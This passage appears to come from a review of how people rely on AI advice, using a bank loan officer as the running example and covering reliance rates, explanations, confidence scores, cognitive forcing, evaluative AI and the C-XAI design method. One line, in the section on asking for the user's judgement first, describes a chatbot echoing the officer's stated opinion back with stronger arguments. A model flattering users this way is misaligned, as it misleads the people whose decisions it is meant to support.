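Here IA is the number of cases where the user starts right and the advice is incorrect (20), and CA is the number where the user starts wrong and the advice is correct (40). The officer fails the test, since 8 is less than 10. Either keeping the right answer in 13 of the 20 cases or adopting the correct advice in 35 of the 40 would raise the final accuracy to 78%, better than the officer or the AI alone.

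Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on an AI appropriately only if they do better with it than either does alone. But if the bank's rules require a person to make the decision, an improvement from 55% to 73% is worth having even if it falls short of this strict standard.

Ten of the 22 experiments in the review use these two rates. Another ten use an older measure, which counts how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. For the officer, that figure would be 17 out of 25, or 68%, including five cases the officer would have got wrong anyway. Percentages from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

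The two rates also have drawbacks. Asking for a first decision changes the task, since people who have already committed to an answer may give the advice less weight. Researchers also need the correct answers, which the bank has only for the loans it granted. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that research on trust mostly explains how people come to rely on advice, not how to judge whether to rely on a particular recommendation.

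### What explanations do to the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the selected reviews. Participants whose first judgment was wrong adopted correct advice in 30% of cases without an explanation and in 39% when the system highlighted influential words, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants whose first judgment was right rejected wrong advice in 72% of cases without an explanation and in 69% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

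The highlighting did not change how much participants trusted the AI. But participants who trusted it more adopted correct advice more often and rejected wrong advice less often. A designer who only raises trust can therefore expect to improve the first rate and worsen the second.

Other experiments found a similar imbalance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed influential features, but they rejected less wrong advice than people who saw no examples. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so the explanations did not help them tell good advice from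 bad.

If explanations mainly persuade users to accept advice, a system could show them selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope that users will reject correct advice less often, with a smaller rise in accepted wrong advice than if explanations were always shown. The system would first have to estimate the user's trust.

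*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds: informing users how reliable the system is, and getting them to examine the evidence themselves.

### Showing confidence and known limits

If the AI's overall accuracy is 75%, the officer can expect it to be wrong on 25 of the 100 loans, but can't tell which ones. With a confidence score for each loan, the officer might be able to identify them. As Ma explains, the score is usually the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and users can take it into account when deciding whether to follow the advice.

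This works only if the confidence score is lower when the AI is wrong. Suppose the score is low in 10 of the 20 cases where the officer is right and the AI wrong, and in 5 of the 40 where the AI is right and the officer wrong. An officer who rejects low-confidence advice and follows the rest would get 80 of the 100 loans right. If the score were always high, the same officer would follow the AI every time and get 75 right. Participants complained that scores were always high in the customer service prototype by Reinhard and colleagues.

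The evidence that people use confidence scores this well is weak. Raees and Papangelis report that showing uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one experiment for this. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on language models. But people who rely on a model less don't necessarily rely on it more appropriately. If a warning made the officer reject four more pieces of wrong advice and four more pieces of correct advice, accuracy would stay at 73%.

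A description of the system's known limits can help users recognise mistakes that follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these systematic errors from random ones, which nobody can learn to recognise. An officer who reads that the income figures lag behind job changes knows when to doubt the score. If all the errors were random, the officer could do no better than to follow either the system or their own judgement, whichever is right more often.

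A system can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain, as the NIST principle on knowledge limits requires. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that withholding advice reduced the harm from accepting wrong output but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). A hospital might reject such a system if a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm.

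### Asking for the user's judgement first

People who see a recommendation first may read the rest of the file in its light. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four versions that other researchers have tried:

- The system shows its recommendation only on request.
- Users decide first, then see the recommendation and may change their minds.
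- Users wait 30 seconds for the recommendation.
- Users see an explanation but no recommendation.

Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing among the few measures with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, but the benefit seems modest. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, as reported in Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), cognitive forcing slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance. Participants also liked these designs least, apparently because they required more thought.

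Professionals may hold on to their first judgement too firmly. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who had to decide first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. At the bank, if deciding first raised the officer's relative self-reliance by 0.10 and lowered the relative AI reliance by 0.10, the officer would get two more cases right but four more wrong.

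Language models add a difficulty because users can tell the model their own opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that what clinicians tell an AI can make its advice better or worse. An officer who types "I would refuse this one" into a chatbot may get the same opinion back, supported by better arguments. The bank should therefore record the officer's first decision where the language model cannot read it.

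### Making explanations easy to check

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, summarises a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that over-reliance can be a deliberate choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they would gain by it. For example, Raees and Papangelis say that people check advice more carefully when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are rating the mood of a tweet.

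Designers can rarely change the stakes of a decision, but they can make the system's output easier to check. If the bank's system shows only that missed payments raised the score by 0.10, the officer has to look for them in the file. If it also shows the two payments with their dates and a link to the account, the officer can see in seconds whether they belong to this applicant. This makes errors in the data easy to catch, but it doesn't show whether the model gives missed payments too much weight.

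In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This fits the advice to make the evidence easy to access, but people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. The interactive formats in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* support the advice more directly, since they helped people find errors.

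### Evidence for and against several options

Miller argues that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. Once the recommendation appears, the system still gives reasons for a single answer, and users tend to fixate on that answer instead of considering others. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, does not have to recommend anything. It narrows the options to a manageable number, lets the user choose which to examine, and gives evidence for and against each.

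In Miller's example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely, and the doctor chooses to examine basal cell carcinoma first. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

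Miller recommends this approach for fairly important decisions that people rarely make and have time to think about, which would exclude an officer with two minutes per application. Miller also acknowledges that users may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that the approach probably requires more mental effort.

Le and colleagues tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence. For a fact x and a possible answer h, it is

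woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 40% of past defaulters had missed payments, compared with 10% of other borrowers. Missed payments then have a weight of log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.39, in favour of default. A positive weight supports an answer and a negative one counts against it.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

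| Result | Recommendation and evidence for it | Evidence for the AI's choice, which stays hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people give an answer and its actual value, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. People scored significantly better with evidence for all three prices than with either alternative, and they took no longer.

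The result depends partly on the AI's high error rate. Compared with showing the recommendation, showing evidence for all three prices reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 75% of the time, they would lose about 5 points of accuracy (7 × 0.75) and gain at most about 5 (21 × 0.25). With an AI more accurate than that, showing the recommendation would lead to more accurate decisions.

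Kornowicz found no benefit from evaluative AI in an experiment where 375 people estimated the probability that someone earned more than the median income. The average Brier score was 0.173 with a bare recommendation and 0.230 with evaluative AI, though the differences among the five groups were not significant. Each estimate took 52 seconds with evaluative AI and 41 with the recommendation. Participants had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% did so every time, despite a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

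The results may have differed because Kornowicz's question had only two answers. Evidence for a high income is then also evidence against a low one, so showing both sides adds little. With three or more answers, the same fact can support two of them, and a user who sees the case for only one answer would not learn this. Evaluative AI may therefore help a doctor choosing among seven possible diagnoses more than a loan officer predicting whether a borrower will default.

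### Changes that accuracy does not show

A design can also change which mistakes people make. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

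However, people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias". In a loan case, suppose one officer correctly flags 69 of 100 future defaulters and wrongly flags 31 of 100 people who would repay. A second officer correctly flags 84 and wrongly flags 50. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 69% and 67%, but the second officer would refuse 19 more people who would have repaid.

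Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Without AI, Benk and Miller's participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold may have brought them closer to a sensible balance. The design with a recommendation and an explanation lowered the threshold most. Participants who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing cases where a theme was present from cases where it was absent, but their thresholds were no different.

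The best evidence from professionals favours a single recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice, shown in all but one case. Five specialists had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

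| Form of advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, so the trial does not establish that any form of advice is better than none. But it shows that a recommendation need not make experts passive. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar but better treatment, such as one with a different amount of fluid. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

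The alternatives were also less popular. Several physicians disliked seeing conflicting options with similar confidence, and 23 said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid. The trial is a reason to doubt that replacing a recommendation with a list of options will make experts think more carefully, although it did not fully test evaluative AI because the physicians could not choose which treatments to examine.

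It also shows that the two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI both start wrong. A physician who turns a poor recommendation into a good treatment may have used the advice very well without following it or keeping their first decision. Tests with more than two possible answers should count these cases separately.

### Choosing a remedy with C-XAI

Because each remedy has costs, designers need to know what is going wrong before they choose one. Naiseh (2021), in *C-XAI*, developed a design method for this purpose with experts, practitioners and people who use AI at work. It is meant to help users calibrate their trust, so that they know when to believe a recommendation. Naiseh calls any limitation of the interface that may prevent this a "trust calibration risk". The method has four phases, with the loan examples added here:

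1. **Identification:** designers find out who uses the system, for which tasks, and what each task requires them to understand. An officer may need to know whether the model has seen the applicant's new salary.
2. **Assessment:** they examine the available explanation methods and look for risks. A table of 18 contributions may be so long that officers stop reading it.
3. **Selection and implementation:** they choose an explanation and design the screen to reduce those risks, perhaps by showing the two largest contributions first.
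4. **Evaluation:** they check the result with users.

Naiseh found that users repeatedly skipped explanations or misapplied them. These two errors need different remedies. Having officers decide first may make them pay more attention to an explanation they used to skip, but it won't help an officer who misreads a contribution of 0.20 as how much the score would fall if the applicant paid off the debt.

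In Naiseh's evaluation with experts and end-users, C-XAI helped participants understand the design problem and develop interfaces meant to address it. The evaluation was qualitative, so it does not show how much better people judge advice with these interfaces. The bank could measure this by giving its officers another 100 old loans on the new screen and recalculating the two rates.
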